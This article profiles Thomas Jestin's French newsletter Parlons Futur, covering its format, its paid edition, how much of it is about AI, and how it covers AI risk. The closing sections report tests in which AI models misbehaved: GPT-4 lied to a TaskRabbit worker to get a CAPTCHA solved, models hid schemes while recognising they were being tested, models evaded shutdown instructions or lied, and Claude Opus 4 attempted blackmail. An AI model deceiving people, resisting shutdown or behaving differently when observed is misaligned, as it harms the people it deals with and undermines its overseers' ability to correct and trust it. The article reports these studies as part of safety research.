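# Parlons Futur: Thomas Jestin's French newsletter and its coverage of AI

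## What is Parlons Futur, who writes it and who reads it?

Parlons Futur ("Let's Talk Future") is a French email newsletter in which the entrepreneur Thomas Jestin selects and summarises news about technology, science, economics, geopolitics, defence and space. He publishes it on Substack, a platform where writers can email their readers, keep a web archive and charge for subscriptions. Each issue consists of items, which are single pieces of news, usually presented as a headline with a few bullet points under it. Jestin takes much of the news from English-language outlets such as *The Economist*, *The Guardian* and *MIT Technology Review*. He often leaves the text in English and adds a French headline above it or a French word in brackets after a difficult term. A growing share of the newsletter is about artificial intelligence (AI).

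The newsletter was running by October 2019. Jestin doesn't date issues in their text, but the events he reports usually place an issue to within a week or two. The earliest known issue, *Robot fait sa gym, la fusée d'Elon*, describes at length the Starship rocket that Elon Musk had presented "last Saturday". That was 28 September 2019, so the email went out in the first days of October. In it, Jestin introduces himself as the newsletter's author and promises a digest every week ("well, that's the goal"), but he doesn't welcome readers or announce a launch, so it may not be the first issue.

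The newsletter already covered a wide range of subjects, including a robot's gymnastics, *The Atlantic*'s list of the fifty greatest inventions since the wheel, AI agents that learned to use tools while playing hide-and-seek, growth in Ivory Coast, new types of nuclear reactor and a plan to farm seaweed on three percent of the oceans. Jestin, who calls himself passionate about SpaceX, ends the Starship item by saying that sending people to Mars would be a terrible mistake, because human microbes could spoil the search for Martian life. He had previously argued this in a book, on a website and in an op-ed for *L'Express*.

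In that autumn's issues he described himself as an entrepreneur in Singapore and a board member of Live with AI, a think tank on how people can learn to live with the technology. By about December 2019, in *Les baleines, la solution au réchauffement climatique*, he gave his position as chief executive and co-founder of KRDS, a digital agency with offices in six countries between France and Asia. By October 2021 he listed membership of another think tank, NXU, instead of his Live with AI seat, and in April 2023 he was still chief executive of KRDS. He says he has written more than fifty articles, many of them in *Journal du Net*, *L'Express*, *Les Échos* and the *Huffington Post*. In one, from 2017, he predicted that AI would one day generate an episode of *Game of Thrones* in a second. He presents himself as a businessman who writes columns, not as a reporter or an AI researcher.

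By late May 2025, the introduction mentions a different company. *AI existential risk; robot mille-pattes; moto volante; robot devient fou*, dated here from the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, describes Jestin as co-founder of YeldaAI, which develops AI that answers the telephone for public bodies and businesses. He therefore has a direct commercial interest in AI, since his company stands to gain if readers come to believe that machines can talk to customers as well as people do.

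He discloses this interest in some issues but not in others. He mentions YeldaAI in the introduction to *Tout brûler jusqu'à la Manche*, from about December 2025, but not in the introductions to two free issues from November 2025, *Sora 2 vs Veo 3.1; Why humanoids will fail* and *The AI bubble*, which give his first name and a link to further information. The omission matters most in *The AI bubble*, because Jestin uses that issue to advertise a special edition on whether AI is a financial bubble, and the co-founder of an AI company is not neutral on that question. The omission is not in itself evidence of a slant. In the other November issue, he gave prominent space to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who calls the hopes for humanoid robots "pure fantasy thinking", and to a report on workers who hand their bosses shoddy AI-written documents.

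### An issue from top to bottom

Jestin's *Mouse has 2 biological dads; GPT4 saved this dog* appears to date from about April 2023, since it covers the open letter that had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It uses the newsletter's most settled layout, with a subject line in English and a subtitle in French. A greeting and a one-sentence description of the newsletter come next, followed by the first section, which is presented as the first course of a meal.

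"L'apéro" (pre-dinner drinks) has about sixteen short items. A typical one is about mice born from eggs that scientists made from male skin cells. Jestin gives an English headline with the French for "eggs" in brackets, a link marked "source", a few bullet points on the method and a closing caution that the success rate was barely above one percent. Other items are a single line, such as a link to AI-generated pictures of the Pope and a joke about how many people work at Google ("about half").

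Jestin likes to contrast one item with another. After a story about GPT-4 supposedly saving a dog's life, he describes a neuroscientist's test in which the same system, asked for the third word of the question, answered "third". He then quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubted that anyone could align such a system. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Elsewhere in the apéro, he relays a survey that asked researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

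The longer pieces are in a section named "À table !", the call to dinner, which follows a request to forward the email by WhatsApp. Jestin lists his latest podcasts there, then summarises a half-hour radio interview with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The summary covers LLaMA, Meta's large language model, an AI system trained on text to predict and produce language, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. LeCun says that new jobs will replace the lost ones and gives YouTubers and influencers as examples. In a note labelled "my comment", Jestin asks whether all the office workers can really become influencers. He argues that disruptive firms hire far fewer people than their rivals lay off, and that most of the rest move into less productive sectors or into hard, badly paid work such as deliveries and warehouses.

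The next piece explains when automation creates jobs and when it destroys them. Machines first cut the cost of making a product, and competition forces firms to lower their prices. Demand then soars, and firms hire people for the tasks machines cannot yet do. Once customers have all they want, sales stop rising while productivity continues to grow, so employment falls. Farming lost so many of its workers this way. The last and longest piece sorts opinion on the open letter into four camps. One camp holds that the letter understates existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

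Under the heading "L'addition ?" ("The bill?"), Jestin explains that the newsletter is free and that readers who want to encourage his "modest work" can forward the email, star it or click on the heart at the bottom. He said in 2019 that starring the email helps keep mail programs from treating the newsletter as spam. The issue ends with a note about Jestin, "the cook", that mentions KRDS, NXU, Singapore and the fifty articles.

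Earlier issues had more sections, named after parts of a meal. *Cette main robot apprend toute seule à résoudre un Rubik's cube*, from about late October 2019, had a menu listing sixteen main stories. Jestin summarised five in the email and eleven on his own site, ParlonsFutur.com. Dessert was a selection of his tweets. About a month later, *Immeubles en bois, designer babies, semaine de 4 jours* added a *trou normand* (the glass of spirits that some French diners take between courses) and coffee, in the form of links to earlier issues. By October 2021, Jestin had dropped the menu and the dessert and no longer continued the issue on his website.

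### Less often, about more

Jestin describes the newsletter in nearly the same words at the top of every issue. The first part to change was the promise of a weekly issue. In *Sinatra chante Toxic de B. Spears; usurper Musk sur Zoom*, probably from 2020, he changed "Every week (or almost)" to "every week (mmm, or almost)" and admitted that the news came from "the last few weeks". By *Pas de livre sans sous-vêtement, Musk impose le net aux Taliban*, apparently from 2021, the wording was "once a week at most", and it has not changed since.

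The list of subjects grew in the meantime. Until 2021 it consisted of technology, science and economics. An October 2021 issue, which reports the approval of the first malaria vaccine, also lists geopolitics and defence. Around the autumn of 2023, in *World's largest aircraft; le SpaceX français*, Jestin began to mention that he mixes English and French sources. Space was added only between the two free issues of November 2025, six years after that long account of Starship. AI has never been listed separately. It comes under technology, even in issues like *Superhuman*, from about March 2023, which Jestin introduced as "very AI-focused, again".

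Free issues can come out less often than the maximum Jestin promises. In late November 2025, he refers to an item he had shared "last time", and that item is in the issue from the start of the month. About three weeks therefore separated two consecutive free issues, though he had promised paying readers a separate email in between.

### The paid edition

That second email is the largest change since 2023. By spring 2025 Jestin had divided the newsletter into a free edition, sent to everyone on the list, and a paid edition that summarizes long articles from major newspapers. He says the paid edition costs about one coffee a week, the minimum Substack allows, but he doesn't give the price in euros in the emails. Paying subscribers can also read the archive of paid editions.

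The free edition is now a long series of short items, followed by a list of padlocked headlines for subscriber-only articles. The May 2025 edition had more than thirty items and six padlocked headlines, including one for an article on AI systems that cheat and another for an article on why kerosene did not save the sperm whale. The special edition on the AI bubble was also for subscribers.

As a result, readers who do not pay get more news and less argument. In early November 2025 Jestin told all readers, in a few bullet points, that Brooks expects no useful humanoid robots for a long time because they will not learn to use their hands. Brooks gives his reasons in a very long essay, and Jestin reserved the summary of it for paying subscribers. In April 2023 the equivalent pieces, on LeCun and on the open letter, had been free. Paying subscribers may not receive everything in the week he names,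 either. An article on what would happen if AI made economic growth explode is on the padlocked list in both November issues, so either its summary came late or Jestin advertised it twice.

### The podcast

Jestin also makes a podcast called Parlons Futur. In the earliest known issue of the newsletter, he shared a conversation in English with Nicolas Colin, co-founder of the start-up investor The Family, recorded in Singapore that March. It ran for more than an hour and forty minutes, and Jestin supplied a transcript and timestamps. He had already interviewed the economist and essayist Jacques Attali.

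Interviews have remained one half of the format. Later guests include Philippe Bihouix, co-author of a comic book about natural resources, and, in Jestin's *How a professor fought AI with AI*, the defence consultant Stéphane Audrand, who discusses a possible Russian war in Europe. In the other half, Jestin talks alone, summarising books, explaining an idea or correcting other people's coverage. In spring 2023, for example, he went through an edition of the television discussion show *C dans l'air* and pointed out where its coverage of AI was imprecise or incomplete. A few of the solo episodes deal with the dangers of AI.

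The directory podcastai.com lists the 2 July 2025 episode of Jestin's *Parlons Futur* as the 61st. The five most recent episodes at that point came out over about twelve weeks and lasted between 9 and 71 minutes.

### The readers

Jestin gives no number of subscribers, free or paid, in the issues from 2019 to 2025. His only readership figure is from late October 2019, when he asked readers to forward the email and said the newsletter had "already more than 20,000 opens". An open is counted each time somebody opens an email, and "already" suggests a running total, which could come from ten issues opened by 2,000 people each or forty opened by 500 each. The figure also predates the paid edition and ChatGPT. The length of the podcast's run doesn't show how many people listen to it.

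Jestin mentions some well-known admirers, though neither example concerns the newsletter. In 2021 he named Attali among his Twitter followers, and in 2019 he quoted the essayist Laurent Alexandre, who had called one of Jestin's articles on AI "fascinating" even though it argued partly against him.

It is easier to tell whom Jestin writes for than who actually reads him. He writes for people who can follow a page of English if uncommon words such as "centipede" are translated, and who care how many graduates of the elite engineering school Polytechnique leave France. When he reported that the French army would spend 35 million euros on a robotic unit, he remarked that the sum must be missing at least one zero, perhaps two or three.

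## How much of the newsletter is about AI, and how has that changed?

Until 2021, about one item in five was about AI. Since late 2022, the share has been a little over half, peaking at four in five in March 2023. These figures come from a count of fifteen issues from October 2019 to July 2026. Robots and drones, counted separately, became a regular subject only in 2025.

An item counts as AI if its main subject is an AI system, an AI company or a policy on AI. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles have their own column, even when AI controls them, and everything else is "other". Several links under one headline count as one item, so a group of ChatGPT stories that share a headline counts once. For October 2019, the items are the twelve entries in Jestin's menu.

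The dates come from the events Jestin reports in each issue. *Gigantic floating city design* dates from the week in November 2022 when Meta announced CICERO, an AI system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. *Why Google Missed ChatGPT, Is fusion power 2 or 20 years away?* came out soon after a fusion experiment of 5 December 2022. *Wearable robotic tail; robot fait du ping-pong, du patin à glace* reports an announcement that Ukraine's president made on 13 April 2026. The latest known issue, *First synthetic cell, IA déchiffre papyrus carbonisé et déniche footballeurs*, reports a rocket launch in late June 2026.

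| Issue (approximate date) | Items | AI | Robots and drones | Other | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 17% |
| November 2019 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 16% |
| June 2020 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 28% |
| September 2021 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 13% |
| Late November 2022 | 23 | 13 | 1 | 9 | 57% |
| Mid-December 2022 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 50% |
| Late March 2023 | 22 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 82% |
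| Early December 2023 | 36 | 18 | 1 | 17 | 50% |
| Late May 2025 | 36 | 23 | 9 | 4 | 64% |
| Early November 2025 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 5 | 59% |
| Late November 2025 | 38 | 21 | 7 | 10 | 55% |
| Early December 2025 | 32 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 56% |
| Late January 2026 | 39 | 18 | 7 | 14 | 46% |
| Late April 2026 | 27 | 11 | 7 | 9 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 33 | 19 | 4 | 10 | 58% |

The fifteen issues are ones that can still be found online, not a random sample, and none dates from 2024 or from the first ten months of 2022. Stored copies lose the indentation that separates a headline from the bullet points under it, so a second reader's totals might well differ by an item or two. Each item counts equally, whether it is a one-line link to a video or a page-long summary.

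From 2025 on, the count covers only the free edition. The padlocked headlines give some idea of what subscribers receive. In these seven issues, 28 of the 49 padlocked headlines (57 percent) are about AI, compared with 54 percent of the free items. The total includes repeats, since Jestin advertised the piece on explosive economic growth in four issues.

Jestin mostly added AI to the newsletter without dropping other subjects. The four issues up to 2021 each have 9 to 15 items in the "other" column, and the three from 2026 each have 9 to 14. The issues grew from fewer than twenty items to around thirty-five, while the average item got shorter.

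### Before ChatGPT and after

The first issue in the count covered AI alongside fourth-generation nuclear reactors, Starship and a scheme to fertilise the oceans. It had two AI entries. In one, the deepfake researcher Hao Li predicted that anyone would be able to make perfect fake videos within six to twelve months. The other described OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment in detail. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million to learn to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Jestin ended by asking when AI would become decisive in military or corporate planning.

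In June 2020, the AI items Jestin shared were still mostly curiosities: a singing chocolate bar, a programmer who joined a Zoom call using Elon Musk's face, and a computer-generated Frank Sinatra singing Britney Spears. In September 2021 he shared fewer, but one of the two was more significant. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had just produced a database of more than 350,000 structures.

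The share had already passed half before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Jestin doesn't mention the chatbot in the issue from the week of CICERO, but 13 of the issue's 23 items are about AI, including a short notice and a long summary about CICERO. He describes filmmakers who pitch ideas with the image generator DALL-E 2, a comic drawn with its rival Midjourney, and a facial recognition tool that found a Holocaust survivor in a wartime photograph she had never seen. He also recommends GPT-3 as a substitute for Google but warns that such models cannot tell true from false. As a counterexample, he cites Galactica, Meta's model for scientists, which invented papers and which Meta withdrew after three days. The change began before ChatGPT, but without an issue from earlier in 2022 to compare, it is impossible to say when.

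"More crazy ChatGPT stories" appeared in December. In one story, a doctor had the chatbot write to an insurer, with scientific references, to argue for a patient's heart scan. In another, a man who had never learned to code used it to build an Excel tool that saved him hours. Jestin also set out three options for schools whose pupils could now generate essays: move the writing into the classroom, teach pupils to work with AI, or treat its use as plagiarism. The longest piece in that issue, however, was about nuclear fusion.

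By late March 2023, two weeks after the release of GPT-4, 18 of the newsletter's 22 items were about AI. The other four covered an optical switch, a NASA spacesuit, rice grown on China's space station and fusion companies. Jestin explained this "very AI-focused" selection by saying that the world was entering a new era. He reported that an economics professor had bet in January that no AI would reliably get an A in his exams before 2029, and that GPT-4 got an A three months later. He also summarised an experiment in which Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, gave himself half an hour to market an educational game with AI. With fewer than 20 instructions, Mollick got about 9,200 words of text, a website, a dozen images, a voice recording and a video.

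The same issue has a longer item on *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers on their early experiments with GPT-4. Jestin calls the paper "extraordinary" in the headline and quotes its main claims. The researchers wrote that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields without special prompting, often at close to human level. They concluded that the model could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of AGI.

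He then quotes Gary Marcus, who called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". Marcus objected that the claim about AGI was open to any interpretation, while GPT-4 still made things up, was unreliable and could not plan complex tasks. He also objected that Microsoft and OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's design nor its training data, so outside scientists could not examine a system the companies were already releasing to the public. He demanded transparency and said that without it society should consider shutting such projects down.

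Jestin quotes Marcus five times and the paper three times, and doesn't say who is right. Marcus has the stronger argument about the definition, at least as Jestin presents the dispute, because the paper calls GPT-4 an incomplete version of something nobody has defined, and that claim is hard to refute. Readers have little evidence for judging what GPT-4 could do, because Jestin includes none of the tasks the researchers gave it.

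By December 2023, AI's share of the newsletter was back to half. Jestin covered the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to fire chief executive Sam Altman in the same issue as a caterpillar that builds a tent and a contest to break the sailing speed record.

### Companies, money and jobs

Google's fortunes are one of the newsletter's longest-running stories. In December 2022 Jestin explained that the company had held back its own chatbot, LaMDA, for fear that confident wrong answers would damage its reputation. In March 2023 he relayed Mollick's poor opinion of Bard, the chatbot Google did release, but added that OpenAI owed its success to the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had introduced in 2017. Nine months later Google was postponing Gemini because it could not match GPT-4. In December 2025 Jestin followed the news of Altman's "code red" at OpenAI with seven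 items in a row about Google, on subjects including Gemini 3, its image generator, its chips and its hiring.

Anthropic's rise came from sales to businesses. In early November 2025, Jestin reported that it had 32 percent of the business market and OpenAI 25 percent, and he passed on the warning that the estimate came from an investor in Anthropic. Three weeks later he wrote that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was putting up to ten billion dollars into Anthropic after saying that he disagreed with almost everything its chief executive said. "Allez comprendre" ("go figure"), Jestin added. By April 2026, buyers of privately traded shares were valuing Anthropic at up to a trillion dollars, more than OpenAI.

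In December 2025, Jestin gave free readers the main figures on a possible AI investment bubble. Big technology companies expected to spend nearly three trillion dollars on AI through 2028 and to generate only about half of that in cash, so the rest would have to come from lenders and outside investors. JPMorgan estimated that AI would need to bring in about 650 billion dollars a year to make the spending worthwhile, thirteen times what it was earning. Jestin also quotes the analyst Benedict Evans, who compares forecasts of computing needs with predictions of internet traffic made in 1998, before anyone knew that YouTube would exist. Jestin doesn't say in the issue whether there is a bubble, but by late January 2026 he was advertising a YouTube podcast on the question.

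In July 2026 Jestin compared what AI companies charge for a million tokens, the fragments of words in which they measure output. The Chinese company DeepSeek charged 87 cents, and Anthropic charged 50 dollars for its model Fable 5. But he also reported a study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model for much the same result, so the price of a finished task is a better guide to cost than the price of a token. In the same issue he reported SoftBank's plan to invest 75 billion euros in French data centres, and a warning from the French digital expert Gilles Babinet that, depending on who the customers are, France might contribute only electricity and security guards.

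Jestin presents the evidence on AI and work as a puzzle. In May 2025 he summarised a Danish study of 25,000 workers in which AI saved users an average of 2.8 percent of their hours, about an hour a week, but created new tasks for 8.4 percent of workers, such as teachers who had to check whether pupils had used ChatGPT. That November he arranged the news under "D'un côté je lis" ("On the one hand, I read") and "Mais de l'autre" ("But on the other"). Under the first he put a Yale study that found no serious disruption of the American job market. Under the second he put a *Figaro* article that linked weak hiring to AI and a statement by Walmart's chief executive that the company would keep growing for three years without adding staff.

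These reports conflict less than the layout suggests. Yale measured changes in the mix of occupations, which can shift slowly even while firms hire fewer people. A December headline about an MIT study, that today's AI can replace the work of more than 20 million Americans, also needs caution. The researchers simulated what AI could do if every employer fully deployed it, and did not count lost jobs. Later items tend to be more reassuring. In April 2026 Jestin reported that jobs and wages were growing in the industries most exposed to AI, and in July that only 11 percent of leading economists expected it to raise unemployment substantially over the next decade.

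His own ideas on work tend to be practical. Applicants can now produce a tailored CV instantly, so employers can no longer learn much about them from a good one. A study of nearly three million freelance job applications found that the best candidates' chances had fallen sharply. Jestin suggests that candidates send a link to a personal video.

In a December 2022 item, Jestin praised the telephone robot that the start-up Yelda had installed at the town hall of Plaisir, near Paris, and noted "for transparency" that two of his business partners had founded the company. A year later he listed himself as a co-founder.

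### Robots and drones

Among the issues counted, those from before 2025 each have at most one item on robots or drones, while every later issue has at least four. Many of these items are videos of humanoid robots, often from the manufacturers. In January 2026, Jestin showed one emptying a dishwasher in four minutes. In April, a robot made by the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. A year earlier it had taken more than two hours and forty minutes.

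Such demonstrations are better evidence of balance and speed than of usefulness. Rodney Brooks's objection concerns hands, which a robot doesn't need for running or skating. When 1X put its household robot NEO on sale for 20,000 dollars, Jestin wrote that he was "très sceptique" and followed the news with the views of Brooks and Yann LeCun, who said that the industry had "no idea" how to make its robots smart enough to be generally useful. Jestin also includes unflattering details. In July 2026 he reported that a robot that reached the top of a 6,000-metre volcano in Ecuador had walked the gentler sections by itself and that people had carried it up the rest.

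The military items began in 2021 with Jestin's summary of an article in which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that cheap Turkish drones had decided battles in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. Since 2025 they have mainly been about Ukraine. The subject line of a summer 2025 issue was *Robot capture des soldats russes, joue au ping-pong, plie le linge* ("Robot captures Russian soldiers, plays ping-pong, folds laundry"). In November Jestin described a Ukrainian machine with a heavy gun that held a crossroads for six weeks. Its operators drove it out every morning and back every night.

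In April 2026 Jestin gave Ukraine its own heading, "a lot to say!". He reported President Zelensky's announcement on 13 April that the army had taken a Russian position using only ground robots and drones. Ukraine's drone commander said that his forces, two percent of the military, accounted for a third of all targets destroyed. Jestin also explained that Ukraine shoots down 50,000-dollar Russian drones with interceptors that cost 2,000 to 5,000 dollars, while a Patriot missile costs four million. The battlefield claims come from the Ukrainian side, and he doesn't compare them with outside estimates.

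That issue has the lowest AI share since 2021. If each entry under the Ukraine heading counts separately, robots and drones make up at least as much of it as AI does, at about a third of the items each. This isn't a turn away from AI, though, since all four padlocked headlines in the issue are about AI, and the free edition was back at 58 percent in July. AI's share of the free edition fell from 59 percent in 2025 to 48 percent in 2026, but its share of padlocked headlines rose from 44 to 71 percent. Jestin may be shifting his AI coverage towards paying readers, although a few dozen headlines are weak evidence for that.

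### What kept its place

Of the other subjects, space has appeared most consistently. Thirteen of the fifteen issues have at least one space item that is not about AI, from Starship in 2019 to a SpaceX capsule for delivering cargo from orbit in 2026. The newsletter also still covers biology. In November 2025 Jestin explained how bowhead whales, which may live for 268 years, repair their DNA unusually quickly and accurately, and the July 2026 subject line began with a cell that scientists said they had built from scratch.

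The newsletter covers energy less than it used to. In 2019 and 2022 Jestin wrote long explanations of reactors and fusion, but the two most recent issues in the count have no energy item unrelated to AI. He now writes about electricity mostly as something data centres need. In November 2025 he reported that OpenAI's new data centres would draw more power than New York City and that Microsoft lacked the electricity to switch on all its AI chips.

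AI has also spread into subjects that used to be separate from it. The July 2026 items on a papyrus scroll charred by Vesuvius and on young Brazilian footballers would probably have counted as archaeology and sport in 2019, but they now count as AI because an AI system read the scroll and rated the players.

History still has its own heading, "Parlons Passé" ("Let's Talk Past"), a play on the newsletter's name. In 2021, Jestin used it to share the theory that Europe owes the printed book partly to underwear, because papermakers used old linen. In July 2026, he used it to explain that anyone with European ancestry almost certainly descends from Charlemagne but almost certainly has none of his DNA.

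## What does it tell readers about the risks of AI?

Jestin covers AI risk most fully in an April 2023 article on the open letter calling for every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate all jobs and perhaps one day replace humanity, at the risk of losing control of civilisation. Jestin notes that these worries range from short-term to long-term. He then sorts the AI world's reactions into four camps, which he acknowledges is a simplification.

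### Four camps and a letter

People in one camp signed the letter or share its worries. Jestin's main example is Yoshua Bengio, one of the three "godfathers" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Bengio signed the letter and had written that researchers should study both dangers that are easy to predict, such as political manipulation, and those that are hard to predict, such as systems that cause harm against their programmers' intentions. Geoffrey Hinton, another of the three, was then at Google and did not sign. Jestin includes him because he had said that general-purpose AI might be less than 20 years away and that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would try to wipe out humanity.

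The linguist Emily Bender and the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell refused to sign for a different reason. In Jestin's summary, they thought the letter focused on distant, science-fiction risks and neglected present ones such as biased algorithms, loss of privacy, disinformation and environmental damage. He adds examples from *The New York Times*, including users who become attached to chatbots or mistake them for people. He recalls that in 2020 Google stopped Gebru and Mitchell from publishing a paper that warned of abusive and discriminatory output from large language models.

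Others expect AI research to solve the problems AI creates, and think the benefits are already immense while the dangers are still too small to justify stopping. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Jestin calls the pioneer of alignment research, found the letter too weak. He wrote in *Time* that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

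This describes the disagreement better than a list of supporters and opponents would have. Bender and Yudkowsky both declined to sign, but she regards the outcome he considers obvious as science fiction. It also improves on Jestin's late March issue, where he relayed a simpler division between "AI ethics" researchers, who study bias and misrepresentation, and "AI safety" researchers, who study existential risk.

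But the scheme mixes two questions, how dangerous AI is and whether a pause would help. Hinton doesn't call for a pause in any of the remarks Jestin quotes. His "bigger issue" was that AI could give a handful of companies or governments enormous power, which is a different risk from biased algorithms or extinction. The dispute with Bender and her colleagues is also less clear than it looks. Two of the letter's four questions are about propaganda and jobs, so the critics' complaint must be about emphasis or framing, and readers need the critics' own words to understand it. Jestin quotes Bengio, Hinton and Yudkowsky directly but only links to Bender's reply.

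Jestin names nobody who thinks more research is the answer. Yann LeCun, the remaining godfather, is an obvious candidate, and Jestin summarises a radio interview with him a little higher in the same email. LeCun said that a pause made no sense and that the best way to deal with AI's problems was to continue the research. He favoured regulation where lives are at stake, as in driverless cars and medical diagnosis, and compared the disruption from AI to that caused by printing. But he is more optimistic than the camp Jestin describes, whose members think the risks are not *yet* high enough. LeCun said it was "obvious" that AI would eventually surpass human intelligence at every level, and that people had no reason to fear it even then, because it would amplify their own.

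Readers of the article learn Yudkowsky's conclusion but not how he reaches it. Jestin links to a podcast episode he had recorded summarising the thesis. In the email he concentrates on Yudkowsky's influence, quoting *The New York Times* on his part in the creation of OpenAI and DeepMind and on his followers inside the leading laboratories. Many of them think they should build the technology because they understand its dangers best. Readers would have to look elsewhere for the objections, for example to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a four-hour interview in which the host, who still thought doom unlikely, put his reasons to Yudkowsky.

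Jestin gives OpenAI a separate note because he finds it "assez ambivalent" ("rather ambivalent"). The company's leaders had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. Chief executive Sam Altman said he was "a bit scared" and mentioned disinformation and cyberattacks. He also wanted to keep releasing systems while the stakes were low, so that society could adapt and OpenAI could learn from its mistakes. Someone can consistently believe that a technology is dangerous and that gradual release is the safest way to introduce it, but these statements leave OpenAI to decide when review and limits are needed.

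The article ends with a remark from Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. He said that nobody would start a training run bigger than GPT-4's for six to nine months anyway, because the necessary chips still had to be installed. If he was right, a six-month pause would have changed very little, including for the laboratories.

Jestin's placement of Hinton held up well. Hinton left Google in early May, and Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he had changed his mind about how human and digital intelligence compare and now wanted people to confront the existential danger. Altman soon became harder to place. He, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement, reproduced in BetaKit's *Public letter escalation*, that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The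 statement did not demand a pause, so the head of a company building such systems could sign it.

### The reminders of 2025

Two years later, Jestin made the case for worry much more briefly. The issue from about late May 2025 has "AI existential risk" at the start of its subject line and, inside, a list of "quick reminders" on the subject. It has three points:

1. The three most cited AI researchers of all time, Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, are openly concerned, and one of them puts the risk of extinction above 50 percent.
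2. The heads of the four leading AI companies have all acknowledged that the risk is real.
3. Half of the AI researchers in a survey gave extinction a probability of at least ten percent.

He used the same points in a twelve-minute podcast episode, *IA : "un risque existentiel non négligeable"*, released on 12 June 2025 and listed in the directory podcastai.com.

Jestin supports the second point with an undated quotation from each company head, and some of the quotations are old. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded. Dario Amodei said in a 2017 podcast interview that he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity. He worked at OpenAI then, and Anthropic, which he now runs, did not exist. Musk's estimate of "10% or 20%" is from March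 2024. A reader in 2025 would naturally take these as the current opinions of four chief executives. Altman had no AI product to promote in 2015, but the 2023 statement would have been more recent evidence of his view.

The four men also don't make the same claim. Amodei was talking about what is possible, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said only that the probability was "definitely non-zero" and that work on the problem was urgent. Musk gave a probability of 10 or 20 percent and says he agrees with Hinton on it. The researcher who puts the risk above 50 percent is therefore Bengio or Sutskever, unless the list contains two different figures for Hinton.

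The list shows that novelists and film-makers aren't the only people who worry about AI wiping out humanity, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. Expert opinion is most reliable when the experts have a tested theory or a record of successful predictions, and nobody has either for machines more intelligent than people. Jestin had quoted a similar objection in the December 2023 issue, from the analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote that Hinton "is worried because he doesn't know, not because he does", and called this "an odd kind of argument from authority". If nobody understands intelligence well enough to predict what a superhuman system would do, Evans's point also counts against confident reassurance from experts such as LeCun.

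Whether the experts agree also depends on which ones are chosen. The three godfathers disagreed in April 2023. Ranking researchers by citations replaces LeCun with Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the three in that group agree. The survey gives a broader picture, though its result depends on who answered and exactly what they were asked.

Jestin comes closer to an argument just above the list, where he quotes Bengio's TED talk of April 2025. Bengio expects AI systems to become smarter than people and to acquire their own goals, which may conflict with human ones. He says that nobody knows how to prevent this and that current methods of training AI agents are unsafe. Just below the list, Jestin reports Amodei's admission that nobody understands in detail why a model makes the choices it does, and a finding by Anthropic researchers that models don't accurately describe their own reasoning.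 Together, these items explain why the problem might be hard to notice in time, though Jestin leaves readers to make the connection.

### Tests of real models

Since GPT-4 came out, Jestin has reported on experiments, which give readers information that a list of worried experts cannot. In the March 2023 issue he described how OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, to test whether they could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They could not, but in one exercise GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if he was dealing with a robot, the model answered that it had poor eyesight.

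Jestin included both results, showing readers that the model could tell a useful lie but was far from able to take over the world. In the same issue, he summarised an essay by Bill Gates, who thought that machines might one day run out of control but that the latest breakthroughs had not made the problem more urgent.

The later tests are about what models do when their makers' wishes conflict with another aim. In early November 2025 Jestin reported on OpenAI's attempt to train models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue hidden aims while appearing to obey. A model would often recognise that it was in a test, and the researchers warned that such training might only teach it to scheme "more carefully and covertly". This makes it hard to check a model's safety by watching its behaviour, because a model may behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test. Three weeks later Jestin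 reported that Palisade Research, which studies how controllable AI is, had repeated and confirmed its finding that models threatened with shutdown may evade instructions or lie.

He had reported a similar result, Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail, in May 2025. In July 2026 he passed on Anthropic's explanation that the model had learned the behaviour mainly from internet texts about evil, self-preserving machines. If that explanation is right, the cause is less sinister than a will to live, but the blackmail would do its victim about as much harm.

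### LeCun and Huang against the alarm

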